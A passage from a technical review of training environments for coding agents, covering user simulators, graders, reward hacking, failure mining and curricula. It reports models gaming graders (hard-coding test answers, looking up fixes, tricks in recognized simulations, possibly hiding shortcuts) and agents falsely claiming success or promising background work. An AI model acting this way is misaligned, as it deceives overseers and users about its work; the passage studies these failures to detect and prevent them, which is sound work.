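Kim and colleagues tested this design on 89 sessions, 65 of them from SWE-Together. They first had each simulator write the user's next reply at points in the original recordings, and a language model rated how similar each reply was to the user's real one. They then repeated the test with reworded versions of the sessions.

Their third test examined what happens when the agent behaves differently. No recording shows how the user would have replied in that case, but it does show what the user objected to. The researchers therefore ran each task with one agent that had instructions to repeat the actions the user disliked and another that had instructions to avoid them. With a realistic simulated user, the more careful agent should do better. They scored each rollout as follows:

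adjusted success = share of goals met × (real user's messages + 1) / (simulated user's messages + 1)

Both message counts leave out the opening request. If the real user sent three follow-ups, an agent that meets 80% of the goals scores 0.8 × 4/8 = 0.40 after seven simulated follow-ups, or 0.80 after three.

| | SWE-Together's simulator | SWE-WhatIf's simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to real replies, original sessions (0–100) | 45.9 | 49.1 |
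| Similarity to real replies, reworded sessions (0–100) | 44.7 | 45.1 |
| Win rate of the careful agent (50 = chance) | 55.6 | 66.3 |
| Rollouts where it let the agent continue although the real user had stepped in | 96.1% | 5.6% |
| Rollouts where it left out a request that still applied | 35.4% | 21.3% |
| Rollouts where it asked for something too early | 12.9% | 33.1% |
| Rollouts where it asked for extra work | 44.9% | 52.2% |

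In SWE-WhatIf, the careful agent won 52 tasks, lost 23 and tied the rest, a win rate clearly above chance. The win rate in SWE-Together was not clearly above chance. When a new agent left the recorded path, the scripted simulator usually had no suitable message and let the agent carry on. SWE-WhatIf's simulator avoids this, but it makes some demands too early, and in about half of the rollouts it asked for work the real user never wanted. A similarity of about 49 is only around the middle of the scale.

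In a separate study, 16 people who use coding agents read replies from simulated versions of themselves. They marked 49% as sounding like them, 38% as partly like them and 13% as not like them. Several found their simulated selves too formal or wordy, and three found them too insistent.

The kind of user can change which agent does best. Kim and colleagues ran five models once on each of 58 tasks. GPT-6 Sol ranked first on the 35 tasks where none of the user's requests depended on what happened during the work, and fourth on the 23 tasks where some did. The groups are small, but the result suggests that an environment whose simulated user states everything at the start tests a different skill from one whose user reacts to events.

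Even the better simulator has only the information in the session. It treats anything the user didn't object to as accepted, and it ignores new problems that the recorded user never faced. It also reads every tool call, whereas a real user may only skim the agent's work.

### Can a developer recognize a bad simulator?

In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (November 2026), Zhou, Hsu and colleagues damaged a simulator in ten ways to test whether existing evaluation methods would detect the damage. Some changes affected the simulated user's judgment, for example by making it approve broken work, favor one agent or remain critical of good work. Others gave it the wrong goal, removed its requirements, or changed its language or writing style. The rest made it stop too early, reveal all its requirements at once, or help the agent debug its code.

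The researchers counted a change as detected if at least one of a method's scores was reliably lower than for the undamaged simulator. The measures from SWE-Together and SimulatorArena, another evaluation project, each detected six of the ten changes. Two other methods did worse, with VISTA detecting five and Sim2Real detecting none. None of the four methods detected favoritism toward one agent.

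A simulator that approves broken work is especially dangerous for training if its approval affects the reward. Zhou and colleagues compared groups of ordinary simulated sessions with groups in which every simulated user had been told to approve broken work. SWE-Together's best measure distinguished the two kinds of group no better than chance, and VISTA's best measure nearly always scored the approving group higher.

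Simulators can show similar faults even when no one has deliberately damaged them. In one task, a user wanted a YouTube channel with a logo and banner. One agent delivered both image files, while another delivered only prompts for an image generator. The simulated user called both results "perfect." In another session, a real user had complained that a program was "just like not updating," but the simulated user told the agent which line to fix. An agent trained with this simulator could learn to rely on help that most real users can't give.

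Zhou and colleagues built their own evaluation suite, which detected all ten changes. They designed it in response to the gaps they found, so it may do less well on faults they didn't consider. It is also better at detecting a widespread problem than at removing individual bad sessions. When half or fewer of the simulated users in a group approved broken work, the suite's measures of group behavior did no better than chance. Its best measure for individual sessions would have to discard 90% of undamaged sessions to let through only 5% of damaged ones.

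The researchers then compared six simulators on 351 real sessions from 348 users, and none was best on every measure. SimulatorArena's simulator produced the agent ranking closest to the one based on real users' reactions. A simulator built on Claude Sonnet 5 best matched real users' overall behavior, and one built on the model Terra best preserved individual users' goals, requirements and manner. MIMESIS-9B, a model trained specifically to simulate users, came last overall, although it received less information about each user than some of the other simulators did.

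These results support the objection of Jackson and colleagues at Cursor that simulating users "unavoidably introduces modeling error." That error may matter more when the simulator is used to train a model than when it is used to compare agents. A fault that affects all agents equally may leave their ranking unchanged, but a model in training can adapt to it. Neither SWE-Together nor SWE-WhatIf trained an agent with its simulator, so their results don't show how much the error would harm training.

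Developers can limit the damage by keeping the simulated user's feedback out of the reward. SWE-Together's grader scores the final state of the repository, so a simulated user's "perfect" doesn't raise the reward by itself. SWE-WhatIf's adjusted success would be riskier as a training reward because it falls with every extra message from the simulated user, so a model could learn to avoid asking useful questions.

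In Terminal-Universe's sessions with several requests, the simulated user decides on a follow-up request, and an agent writes tests for it before the coding agent starts work. The simulated user sees the test results and turns any failures into ordinary complaints, while the coding agent never sees the tests. The simulated user therefore doesn't have to work out whether the code is correct, but its complaints are only as reliable as the tests.

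### Tests, rubrics and users' reactions

A grader can accept wrong work (a false pass) or reject correct work (a false failure). Each of the common graders makes both mistakes, for different reasons.

| Grader | Typical false pass | Typical false failure |
|---|---|---|
| Tests written by an agent | Code that works only in the cases the tests cover | A correct solution that differs from what the tests expect |
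| A fixed rubric applied by a model | Work that looks right but that the model hasn't run, or that misses only a minor goal | Work that meets the request but not a goal about how the agent should have reached the result |
| Users' reactions | A fault the user didn't notice | Good work that the user rejected unfairly or after a change of mind |

**Tests** take little compute to run and grade every rollout the same way, provided the code behaves consistently. In Terminal-Universe, an agent writes the tests from the task description and the project's files, and a solution must pass them all.

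Even tests from established projects can miss wrong solutions. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) examined 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of past bugs with known correct fixes. Rajan asked models to write changes that pass the tests without solving the problem, then ran them alongside the correct fixes to see whether they behaved differently. One of these false solutions set a connection's security options only for files with the exact names used in the test. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22.4% of the tasks and the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 57.8%, so a grader that seems reliable with one model may fail with a better one.

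Wrong solutions also get into training data. Rajan checked 873 solutions that had passed their tests, from a collection used to train an open coding agent. In 19.4% of them, the code gave a different answer from the correct fix in a case that the task described. Some differences were harmless, such as a different order of results, and a model that reviewed them judged 6.9% of the 873 solutions to be wrong. One of the wrong solutions checked for the random numbers that the tests would use and returned the answers from a prepared table.

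Stricter tests can also reject correct solutions. When Rajan had a model write tests to block particular false solutions, 61.9% of the new tests also rejected the correct fix. This is not an estimate for agent-written tests in general, because blocking a particular false solution is an unusual purpose for a test. But tests based on developers' own code changes have similar problems. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, then later estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken.

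Rajan could find bad tests by running them on the correct fix, but a rebuilt session often doesn't include one. It may contain the original agent's changes, though possibly no one has checked them. A task invented in the same workspace has no earlier solution.

**Rubrics** can cover requirements that are hard to express as tests. For each SWE-Together task, a model writes a list of goals, using the recorded session and sometimes the original solution. Each goal g has a weight w, and the weights add up to 1. The rubric then stays fixed, so that the grader can't adjust it to suit a particular solution. For each attempt, a model inspects the repository, with test results as further evidence, and decides whether each goal was met:

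score = Σ w_g × met_g

Here met_g is 1 if the attempt meets goal g and 0 if it doesn't, and the software rounds the total to two decimal places. Suppose the sales report's rubric gives 0.60 for correct totals, 0.25 for working on days without sales and 0.15 for keeping the layout. An agent that meets the first two goals but ruins the layout scores 0.85, which is just enough to pass, even if the shop owner would reject the report.

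A grader can also fail correct work. When Wu, Zhao and colleagues scored 93 solutions from the original sessions, only 73 passed. A few were incomplete, but about 35% of the unmet goals concerned the process, such as diagnosing the cause before editing or explaining the change to the user. The grader couldn't find evidence of these steps in the code alone. Developers who want to reward such behavior need to give the grader the conversation as well.

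The model that applies a rubric can also be unreliable. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen team tested a model as a judge of whole software projects. It often read the code without running it, sometimes repaired the code before scoring it, and sometimes dismissed failed tests. The team revised the judge's instructions several times. The share of cases in which it picked the best of up to four solutions rose from 57.9% to 67.4%, then fell to 59.6% when the team added still more detailed rules.

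Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplied infrastructure for training Cursor's Composer 2, is more optimistic about judges. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, he argues that judging work is easier than creating it, and recommends splitting a complicated judgment into separate criteria. The Qwen team thinks the reverse is increasingly true for coding agents, because models can now produce complex solutions more easily than anyone can reliably check them. Dzhulgakov still prefers results that software can check exactly, where these are available.

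**Users' reactions** come from the people who know best what they wanted, but they are hard to interpret. The Qwen team studied 125,528 sessions between senior engineers at its company and a coding assistant. Little other data from private, everyday use has been published. A model labeled each of the engineers' replies as a positive, negative or neutral reaction to the previous response. Excluding opening requests, 76.6% were neutral, 20.0% negative and only 3.5% positive. Satisfied users usually moved on to the next request. But a user who hasn't noticed a fault may do the same, so a neutral reply is weak evidence of success.

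Negative reactions were clearer. The labeling model labeled 81.8% of them with high confidence and rated fewer than 1% as unfair to the assistant. It based both labels on the conversation alone, so it could miss cases where the user was wrong about the code or had privately changed their mind.

The reactions were still useful for training. The Qwen team trained one model to imitate all the responses in these sessions, and another to raise the probability of responses that users liked and lower the probability of those they disliked. The model that learned from the reactions solved 59.8% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, compared with 54.2% for the imitation model. On a private benchmark of software tasks, it scored 28.1%, compared with 14.8%.

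This method trains on the original responses and doesn't need a rebuilt environment. If a developer does rebuild the session, the user's old reactions can't directly score a new attempt, because "no, revert it" refers to a change that the new agent may not have made. The reactions can still help the developer write the grader. If the shop owner told the original agent to put the columns back, the developer knows that the layout belongs in the rubric.

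### Does filtering solutions with tests help?

Wu, Zhang and colleagues also used Terminal-Universe to compare training with and without a grader. They trained the same smaller model either on all of Qwen3.7-Max's solutions or on only those that passed the agent-written tests. The scores are averages over six runs on Terminal-Bench 2.1.

| Type of task | Solutions used | Number of solutions | Score | Spread between runs |
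|---|---|---|---|---|
| One workspace | All | 35,100 | 56.0% | 3.3 points |
| One workspace | Passed the tests | 25,400 | 56.4% | 2.6 points |
| Two workspaces | All | 7,100 | 53.2% | 2.1 points |
| Two workspaces | Passed the tests | 3,500 | 55.4% | 2.7 points |

For tasks in one workspace, filtering made no clear difference to the score, but the model needed about 28% fewer solutions to reach it. For the harder tasks with two workspaces, filtering removed half the solutions and raised the score by 2.2 points. That gain is about as large as the spread between runs, so it is plausible but not certain. The teacher also failed these tasks more often, which would leave more bad examples in the unfiltered data.

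Tests had a more visible effect in sessions with several requests. On EvoCode-Bench v2, which uses long series of requests, a model trained only on single requests scored 18.4. Adding sessions with follow-up requests to the training data raised the score to 21.0 when tests had checked each request, but only to 18.8 when they hadn't. Without test results, the simulated user's follow-ups had less direction, and the sessions became longer but worse. The benchmark has only 26 tasks, and the researchers give no spread for these scores. They also measured the share of individual checks passed, which was 76.9% with the tests and 73.2% without them, with spreads of 1.4 and 2.6 points.

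These results also come from supervised fine-tuning, so they don't show how reliable the same tests would be as a reward in reinforcement learning.

### When a model learns to game the grader

Reward hacking means earning a reward without doing the intended task. A single false pass can encourage it, as the formula from the first section shows. Suppose a model attempts a task eight times, failing honestly seven times and passing once by hard-coding the answers the tests check for. With scores of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the false solution gets an advantage of about +2.65 and each honest attempt about −0.38. Training then makes the trick more likely and the honest attempts less likely, even if one of them was nearly right.

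False failures teach the model to prefer a worse solution if it passes while a correct one fails. They can also make a task look harder than it is. The Qwen team found that coding tasks its model never solved were much more likely to have unclear instructions or mismatched tests than tasks it solved often. A developer who keeps unsolved tasks because they seem difficult may be collecting broken ones.

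Models can also find the answer instead of working it out. The Qwen team built coding tasks from past changes on GitHub and removed later versions of the code that would reveal the solution. Its model still looked for ready-made solutions in 4.3% of rollouts, and those rollouts passed 72.3% of the time, compared with 60.0% overall. Workspaces rebuilt from traces can have the same weakness. Terminal-Universe's workspaces have internet access so that agents can install missing software, but this may also let an agent look up a task's solution in a public project.

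The Qwen team responded with a monitor that reads the whole rollout and reduces the reward for suspicious behavior, such as searching for the original fix. The team adds new patterns to the monitor as the model finds new shortcuts. Without the monitor, an average of 28.6% of rollouts on three benchmarks passed the tests while using a shortcut. Training with the monitor reduced this share to 0.6% and raised the share that passed without a detected shortcut from 40.2% to 60.5%. However, the team used the same kind of monitor to train the model and to measure the result, so shortcuts it couldn't recognize would count as legitimate solutions.

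A penalty may also teach the model to hide what it is doing. In *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026) therefore leave the reward for a successful trick unchanged and repair the environment during training. Their system checks that each repair blocks the trick and still allows correct solutions before using it. In controlled experiments, this reduced the rate of reward hacking over the whole training run from 36.9% to 0.06%. The share of new tasks the model could solve in at least one of eight attempts rose from 21.7% to 46.7%. The method did better than penalizing tricks, discarding the rollouts that used them, or repairing the environment only before training.

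The harm from a faulty grader varies. Rajan cites an experiment on short Python exercises in which leaky tests changed performance on new tasks by only 0.20 points. But a November 2025 Anthropic study of reward hacking in production training found that it can lead to wider misbehavior. Cursor has also seen models game its rewards in live training, though there a real customer may notice and complain.

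A model may also behave differently when it recognizes that it isn't dealing with a real user. Federico Cassano, who led research on Composer 2, said in the interview with Sequoia Capital that models sometimes work out that they are in a simulated environment and try tricks to get a better reward. Cassano gave no figures for how often this happens, but said it was one reason Cursor makes its training environments as similar as possible to a user's computer. That is harder with a workspace rebuilt from a trace, where a model may have invented most of the files as well as the user's replies.

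## How do an agent's failures become new tasks and a training sequence?

A company with many thousands of traces has to choose which ones to build on. The next model learns little from sessions the agent handled well, so developers look for failures. They work out what the agent was missing, create tasks that require it, and put those tasks in a useful order.

### Finding failures in logs without scores

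Unlike benchmarks, production logs rarely record whether a run succeeded or failed, and the agent's own account is unreliable. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examines false success, in which an agent reports that it has finished a task although the system's records show that it hasn't. On τ²-Bench, where agents serve simulated customers, the false success rate was 44–52% in areas where nothing else checked the agent's actions and 3% where an independent process could check them.

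Having another model read the log doesn't help much. The researchers tried five judge models and five prompting strategies, and in one setup gave the judge the full specification of the correct result. None scored above 0.65 on a scale where 1 means the judge always rates a false success as more suspicious than a real one, and 0.5 is guessing. The judges relied on the same confident language that makes a false success convincing. Simple statistical classifiers did better. One that used the words of the closing message reached 0.83. On another benchmark, AppWorld, one that used the order of the agent's tool calls reached 0.95. But these classifiers learn from examples with known outcomes, so a company would first have to check a sample of sessions against its own database.

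Software can also look for traces with an unusual shape, such as an agent repeating the same call. This method misses omissions, which look like ordinary text and tool use, according to *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026). For example, if an airline agent rebooks a flight but doesn't refund the fare difference, its trace looks normal.

The user's behavior can also suggest that an agent failed. *TRACE*, an August 2026 system for improving agents' instructions (one of several systems with that name), uses a model to scan complete sessions for signs of failure. Explicit signs include a thumbs-down, a tool error or an abandoned session. Implicit signs include a user repeating a request, rephrasing it or sounding annoyed. A second model then looks for the cause in the suspicious sessions.

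OpenAI has tried a similar search on real ChatGPT conversations from users whose settings allow it (Sheahan, 2026, *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*). It used models to find conversations in which the user's mood worsened, assess whether anything the assistant did might have caused this, and group the diagnoses into common themes. Conversations with a worsening mood were about twice as likely to contain breaches of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave.

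In one of these conversations, a user asked for an Excel macro to delete certain data, without making clear whether to remove only some cells or whole rows. The assistant wrote code that deleted whole rows, without asking which the user meant or suggesting a backup. The mistake became visible only because the user ran the code and came back to report losing all their data. In another conversation, the assistant said it was working in the background, which it could not do, and kept promising to deliver the work while the user waited for hours.

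A doubled rate narrows the search, but most of the conversations it selects may be fine. If 2% of ordinary conversations contained a breach, for example, about 4% of those with a worsening mood would, and the other 96% would be false alarms. The second step, in which a model examines what the assistant did, therefore matters a lot. In OpenAI's tests of this step, GPT-5 found more of the real problems than the older o3 and o1, and its severity ratings were closer to those of human experts. The search also misses conversations in which users stay cheerful because they haven't noticed a fault.

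OpenAI uses mood only to decide which conversations to inspect and doesn't train models to improve mood. Sheahan proposes using the findings to reveal gaps in the Model Spec and in safety research, but doesn't describe using them to build training environments. The conversations are real private data, which is rare in published work, but they are chats rather than long agent sessions.

### From many failures to a few missing capabilities

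Many of an agent's failures may have the same cause. Stanford's *TRACE*, which Kang, Suresh and colleagues released in April 2026, looks for these shared causes and builds training environments around them, rather than turning each failure into its own task. It is unrelated to the browser recorder and the August system of the same name.

The researchers define a capability as one or more actions that an agent must perform to succeed at some set of tasks. Finding the right customer record is one example, since an agent can't cancel a booking or change a seat without it. The system first collects rollouts with known outcomes. A language model reads them and writes a fixed list of candidate capabilities, with a name and description for each. It then goes through every rollout again and gives each capability one of three labels:

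- **Not needed**: the task doesn't require the capability.
- **Present**: the task requires it and the agent used it.
- **Lacking**: the task requires it and the agent didn't use it.

From these labels, the system calculates four numbers for each capability:

error rate on failures = failures labeled lacking / failures labeled lacking or present

error rate on successes = successes labeled lacking / successes labeled lacking or present

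gap = error rate on failures − error rate on successes

coverage = failures labeled lacking / all failures

The system keeps a capability if its gap is at least 0.20 and its coverage at least 0.10. Suppose an airline's agent has completed 200 episodes, of which 80 succeeded and 120 failed:

| | Capability A | Capability B |
|---|---|---|
| Successes that needed it | 60 | 50 |
| Successes that lacked it | 6 | 20 |
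| Error rate on successes | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Failures that needed it | 90 | 60 |
| Failures that lacked it | 45 | 30 |
| Error rate on failures | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Gap | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Coverage | 45/120 = 0.375 | 30/120 = 0.25 |
| Decision | Keep | Drop |

In the failures alone, A and B look equally serious, because the agent lacked each one half the time it was needed. But agents without B often succeeded anyway, so lacking B probably didn't cause the failures. By the researchers' definition, no agent can succeed without a capability that the task needs, so the 20 successes labeled as lacking B suggest that the model mislabeled them or that B was never necessary. The separate coverage threshold is meant to avoid building an environment for a weakness that explains only a handful of failures.

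One pass over the rollouts takes about five minutes, and the researchers repeat the labeling and keep only capabilities that the system selects consistently. On τ²-Bench, they trained four:

| Capability | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| Reasoning about structured data | The agent reads the price of the wrong cabin class, and the payment fails |
| Completing every step | Asked to cancel two reservations and change a third, the agent cancels one and says goodbye |
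| Checking conditions first | The agent cancels a ticket that the airline's rules don't allow it to cancel |
| Calling tools precisely | The agent sends a refund to a gift card instead of the original credit card |

In ten independent runs of the analysis, the first three appeared every time and the fourth appeared eight times.

The method depends on knowing which episodes failed, which is where production logs are weakest. Suppose capability A is completing every step. An agent that stops early and says goodbye looks successful in a log, so 30 of the 45 failures lacking A might be recorded as successes. The error rate for A would then be 36/90, or 0.40, among recorded successes and 15/60, or 0.25, among recorded failures. The gap would fall from 0.40 to −0.15, and the system would discard the agent's most common weakness. Kang and colleagues didn't face this problem because their failures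 came from benchmark rollouts with reliable scores rather than live use.

### One environment for each missing capability

For each capability it keeps, the system has a language model write a new environment from the description of the weakness and the failures that revealed it. The tools keep their original names and formats, but the customers, flights and orders are invented. The system uses the traces only to help decide what the agent should practice, whereas Terminal-Universe's rebuilt workspaces restore recorded sessions.

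The environment for structured data, for example, is a program that creates a small airline or shop database, a customer with a request, and the correct solution. A number called a seed determines the details, so the same seed produces the same task and a new seed produces a different one. The agent talks to a simulated user and calls tools that read or change the database. At the end, the grader compares the database with the correct version and checks what the agent told the customer. The agent scores 1 if both are right and 0.3 if the database is right but the customer got wrong information. Falsely reporting success gets no credit, because the grader checks the database itself.

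The model that writes the environment is instructed to create tasks that the agent already solves about 30–60% of the time, and to include partial scores, like the 0.3 above, so that the attempts in a group rarely all score the same.

The researchers then train a separate adapter for each capability with GRPO. An adapter is a set of additional weights, here about 5% as large as the model, which stays unchanged. They then train a small switch that selects one adapter for each token the model processes, so an agent can use the data adapter while reading a flight list and the tool adapter while making the booking.

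The table shows the results for the weaker of two models they trained, Qwen3-30B-A3B, on τ²-Bench and SWE-bench Verified.

| Method | τ²-Bench | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 32.9% | 26.0% |
| Imitating varied public traces (ADP) | 32.3% | 30.2% |
| Reinforcement learning on the target environment | 37.8% | – |
| Reinforcement learning in general synthetic environments (AWM) | 38.4% | – |
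| Reinforcement learning for software tasks (SWE-RL) | – | 32.6% |
| Describing the missing capabilities in the prompt (GEPA) | 39.6% | 31.0% |
| One capability, one adapter | 40.3% | 36.6% |
| All capabilities, combined adapters | 48.2% | 41.0% |

The full system beat the best outside method by 8.6 points on τ²-Bench and 8.4 on SWE-bench Verified. Further training helped a stronger model, Qwen3.6-27B, less than it helped the weaker one, raising its score from 50.0% to 59.1% on τ²-Bench and from 68.0% to 73.2% on SWE-bench Verified.

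The method in the GEPA row got the same list of missing capabilities but could only describe them to the model, which helped less than practice did. Much of the remaining gain came from keeping the adapters separate. A single adapter trained on all the τ²-Bench environments together reached only 40.9%, hardly better than an adapter for one capability. An earlier version of *TRACE*, which chose one adapter for the whole task, reached 47.0%. A developer who builds the same environments but trains one model on all of them together shouldn't expect the full 15-point improvement.

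The SWE-bench result is also cleaner, because the failures used for diagnosis came from SWE-smith, a separate collection of coding tasks. The τ²-Bench diagnosis used failures on τ²-Bench itself, so although the training tasks were new, failures on the benchmark influenced what they taught. Kang and colleagues also tested the τ²-Bench agent, without further training, on ToolSandBox, another test of tool use. Its average score rose from 0.411 to 0.482 out of 1, compared with 0.430 for ordinary reinforcement learning on τ²-Bench, but the number of perfectly solved tasks rose only from 19 to 20 out of 129.

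### Choosing tasks the model can sometimes solve

A task can target the right weakness and still be useless for training, because GRPO gets no training signal from a group of attempts that all get the same score (see the first section). In some collections, this affects most tasks. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) ran a coding agent eight times on each of 150 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The agent solved 77 tasks every time and 28 never. Only 21 tasks had between two and six successes.

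The chance of getting a mixed group of n attempts depends on the model's pass rate p:

chance of a mixed group = 1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

When a model makes eight attempts at a task it solves half the time, the group has both successes and failures 99% of the time. That chance falls to 57% at a pass rate of 10% and to 15% at 2%. A developer can still use the hardest tasks by making more attempts, but each mixed group then takes more compute.

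The simplest solution is to select tasks by their measured pass rate. In *MintAct*, Gao, Tian and colleagues (2026) did this for a small Apple model that operates phones, computers and websites. They made eight attempts at each task and kept those with mixed results, favoring tasks with a pass rate close to 50%. This left about 3,000 desktop tasks. In *Rufus-Air*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) at Amazon removed tasks that their model already solved and, in most stages of training, those it never solved. They describe this filter as an automatic curriculum because the remaining tasks become harder as the model improves.

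A developer can also change a task's difficulty. *Envs-FORGE* (2026) takes an existing command-line environment and makes it harder, easier or more varied, depending on the current agent. It rewrites the instructions, files, solution and tests together, because changing only the instructions could leave tests that check for the wrong thing. It accepts the new environment only if the reference solution passes the new tests.

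A model may become able to solve a task it now fails by training on other tasks, so discarding the task permanently can be a mistake. Alibaba's *Qwen-UI-Agent*, a model for phones, computers and the web, therefore trains with two pools of tasks. According to the *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026), the active pool holds tasks with intermediate success rates, which get the full number of attempts. Tasks the model can't solve yet go in a monitoring pool and get only a few attempts. Once one of these succeeds, the task moves to the active pool. The system also keeps checking tasks the model has mastered and brings them back if performance declines. The model's own results determine the order of the tasks, so nobody has to arrange them from easy to hard in advance.

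For *Qwen-Planner-Agent* (2026), another Alibaba team changed the reward instead. This agent plans and carries out tasks on phones, mainly through structured tool calls. The training software looks at the success rate of each group of attempts and uses one of three rewards:

| Success rate of the group | Reward for each attempt |
|---|---|
| Low | 1 for success, plus a bonus for confirmed progress |
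| Intermediate | 1 for success |
| High | 1 for success, minus a penalty for wasteful reasoning or tool use |

Eight failed attempts can now get different scores if some made more progress than others, and eight successes can get different scores if some were more efficient. Among successes, GRPO's division by the standard deviation magnifies trivial differences, as Cursor also found, so the team sets a minimum divisor to limit the effect.

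### Repeating the diagnosis after each round

The model's weaknesses change as it learns, so several teams repeat the whole process. In *ClawLoop* (2026), the newly trained agent attempts a set of held-out tasks. For each failure, the agent writes down where the attempt went wrong, why, and what it should have done differently. The system groups these summaries by skill and uses the recurring patterns to guide the next round of task creation.

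In *Qwen-UI-Agent*, an analysis model first reads the complete trace of a failed attempt and determines whether the fault lay with the agent's model, the environment, the task or the grader. On real phones, a lost network connection or a restricted app can end an attempt even when every decision was sound. Such problems go to maintenance. The analysis model sorts failures of the agent's model by cause, such as missing knowledge of an app, ignored constraints or losing track of the situation. The most common and serious causes become goals for the next round, and agents write new tasks, starting states and, where possible, graders for those goals.

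*LegoEnv* (2026) deals with the most ambiguous case, in which a teacher model fails all eight attempts and the task may be broken or just hard. A diagnosis agent compares the attempts with the reference solution and chooses one of four responses. It can report a faulty component, so that every later environment using that component gets the repair. It can revise the instructions for building environments, or add a capability that the collection lacks. If the environment is sound, the system keeps it unchanged as a hard task.

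*Qwen-Planner-Agent*'s developers make several adjustments after each round:

- They reduce the number of tasks the agent has mastered but keep a small set, so that it doesn't lose the skill.
- They give more weight to tasks it completes only sometimes.
- They group failures by cause, such as choosing the wrong tool or stopping too early, into sets for targeted practice.
- They create new tasks only if the existing collection has too few that exercise a missing skill.

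People review the proposed changes and approve the data for the next round. The failures come from training and a separate set of development tasks, and the final benchmark isn't used in the diagnosis. The developers also list deployment traces as a source, which makes this one of the few published systems to connect live use with the creation of new training tasks. But they describe the connection only in general terms and don't say how many tasks came from it.

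Existing tasks are sometimes enough to train on an agent's failures. *Role-Agent* (2026) has the model describe each type of failure and search the existing training tasks for similar situations, which it then practices again. In ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores, the model found only 11 types of failure in all of training. This method takes far fewer resources than building environments, but it can't help with a weakness that no existing task covers.

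Alibaba's *Qwen-UI-Agent* completed 92.2% of tasks on the team's own benchmark for real phones, compared with 84.7% for Claude Opus 4.8. *Qwen-Planner-Agent*, also from Alibaba, had the highest overall score of the systems tested on MobilePA-Bench. The teams also used large numbers of environments and several kinds of training, so these results don't show how much the failure analysis contributed. The Stanford experiments give better evidence on this because they compare targeted environments with other uses of a similar training budget.

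### Reusing the failed trace

All of these methods use failures to create or select tasks, then discard the traces. A developer can also train on the trace itself, since an agent that fails at one task has often done something else correctly. Suppose a customer wants a Thursday flight for under $200, and the airline agent searches every departure and finds that the cheapest costs $230. The agent failed to meet the request, but its trace is a good example of how to answer "What is the cheapest flight on Thursday?"

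Ding (2026), in *AgentHER*, automates this change of goal. The idea comes from hindsight experience replay, a 2017 method that relabels a failed attempt with the goal it did reach. The system works in four steps:

1. A model or a set of rules classifies the failure and discards traces with serious reasoning errors or invented results.
2. The system lists what the agent achieved, using only facts that appear in the tool results.
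3. One language model writes a natural request that the trace would satisfy, and a second model from a different company checks it. If they don't both approve, the first model can try again, up to three attempts in all.
4. The system saves the new request and the original actions as a training example.

Ding applied this to 3,000 failed attempts at tasks on WebArena, a set of working imitation websites, and 5,000 on ToolBench, which tests the use of online tools. The two models accepted 71.5% and 75.5% of the traces. Human reviewers judged about 97% of the accepted WebArena examples correct. Relabeling the 3,000 WebArena traces cost $2.98 and took about 26 minutes.

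Models trained on these examples as well as on successful traces scored 7.6 to 11.4 points higher than models trained on successes alone. Adding the same failures without new goals worked much worse, so the benefit didn't come only from more data. The failures came from GPT-3.5-turbo, an old and weak model that failed often. A current agent would produce fewer failures to relabel, and they might be harder to interpret.

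The relabeled trace is an example to imitate rather than an environment, and it doesn't teach the agent how to handle the original request. In the airline example, the agent should perhaps have offered a Wednesday flight within the customer's budget, but relabeling the trace with a new goal doesn't add that step.

Another approach keeps the original goal but trains only on the useful parts of the trace. Developers often discard every failed run. *Terminal Agents* (Bin, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of command-line agents, points out that this removes many examples of diagnosing and undoing a mistake. *Qwen-UI-Agent* uses a model to extract three kinds of material from both successful and failed runs: stretches of correct steps, the first step at which the agent reconsiders its approach, and the steps that bring it back from an error. It reports that imitating these parts worked at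 least as well as imitating whole runs that had passed an automatic check.

*Qwen-Planner-Agent* uses a mask for the same purpose. The training software leaves a wrong turn in the conversation but excludes it from the calculation that updates the weights:

loss = −(1/Z) × Σ log P(turn | everything before it), summed over the turns not marked as wrong

Z is the number of tokens in the turns that count. If the airline agent opens the wrong booking, notices the name and then opens the right one, the model is trained to make the correction but not the mistake. The mistake stays in its context because the correction would make no sense without it.

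Bin and colleagues list two risks of training on failed or repaired traces. The labels may be wrong, and the model may learn to get stuck in repair loops.

### When the diagnosis is wrong

Masking a wrong turn or writing a task that targets a weakness requires first identifying the turn or the weakness. In nearly all of these systems, a language model does this by reading the trace afterward. Shen and colleagues tested how reliable these judgments are.

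Researchers took failed runs of a coding agent and restored the machine to its state after a particular step. They had the agent continue from there many times and used the share of continuations that succeeded as its chance of success at that point. Suppose the chance is 60% at the start, still 60% after step 11, and 10% after step 12. Because the run failed, the chance fell by 60 percentage points in total. Step 12 accounts for 50 of those points, or 83% of the loss, even if the first error message doesn't appear until step 30.

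Four leading models read 47 failed runs and marked the first mistake in each. At 66% of the steps they marked, the agent's chance of success didn't drop. Only 7 of their 188 answers identified the most damaging step. Two of the models also reported mistakes in 8 of 10 successful runs. A human engineer was much less likely to report mistakes in successful runs, but the agent's chance of success didn't drop at 5 of the 10 tested steps that the engineer had marked.

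A marked step may contain a real mistake, but correcting it wouldn't have changed the result if the agent usually recovers from that mistake or the run was already lost. When the researchers restarted runs at the point where their measurements showed restarting was worthwhile, the expected success rate rose from 44% to 57%. Restarting at the steps the models had marked lowered it by 3 to 8 points.

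This problem is more serious for methods that need to locate the error within a run. *ClawLoop* requires the agent to identify the exact action where an attempt went wrong, and masking depends on labels for individual turns. The Stanford method only needs to know whether a capability was missing somewhere in the run, and its comparison with successful runs removes many of the weaknesses that a model reports by mistake. But a model that is told which runs failed may report more faults in them, which would widen the gap between failed and successful runs for a capability that doesn't matter.

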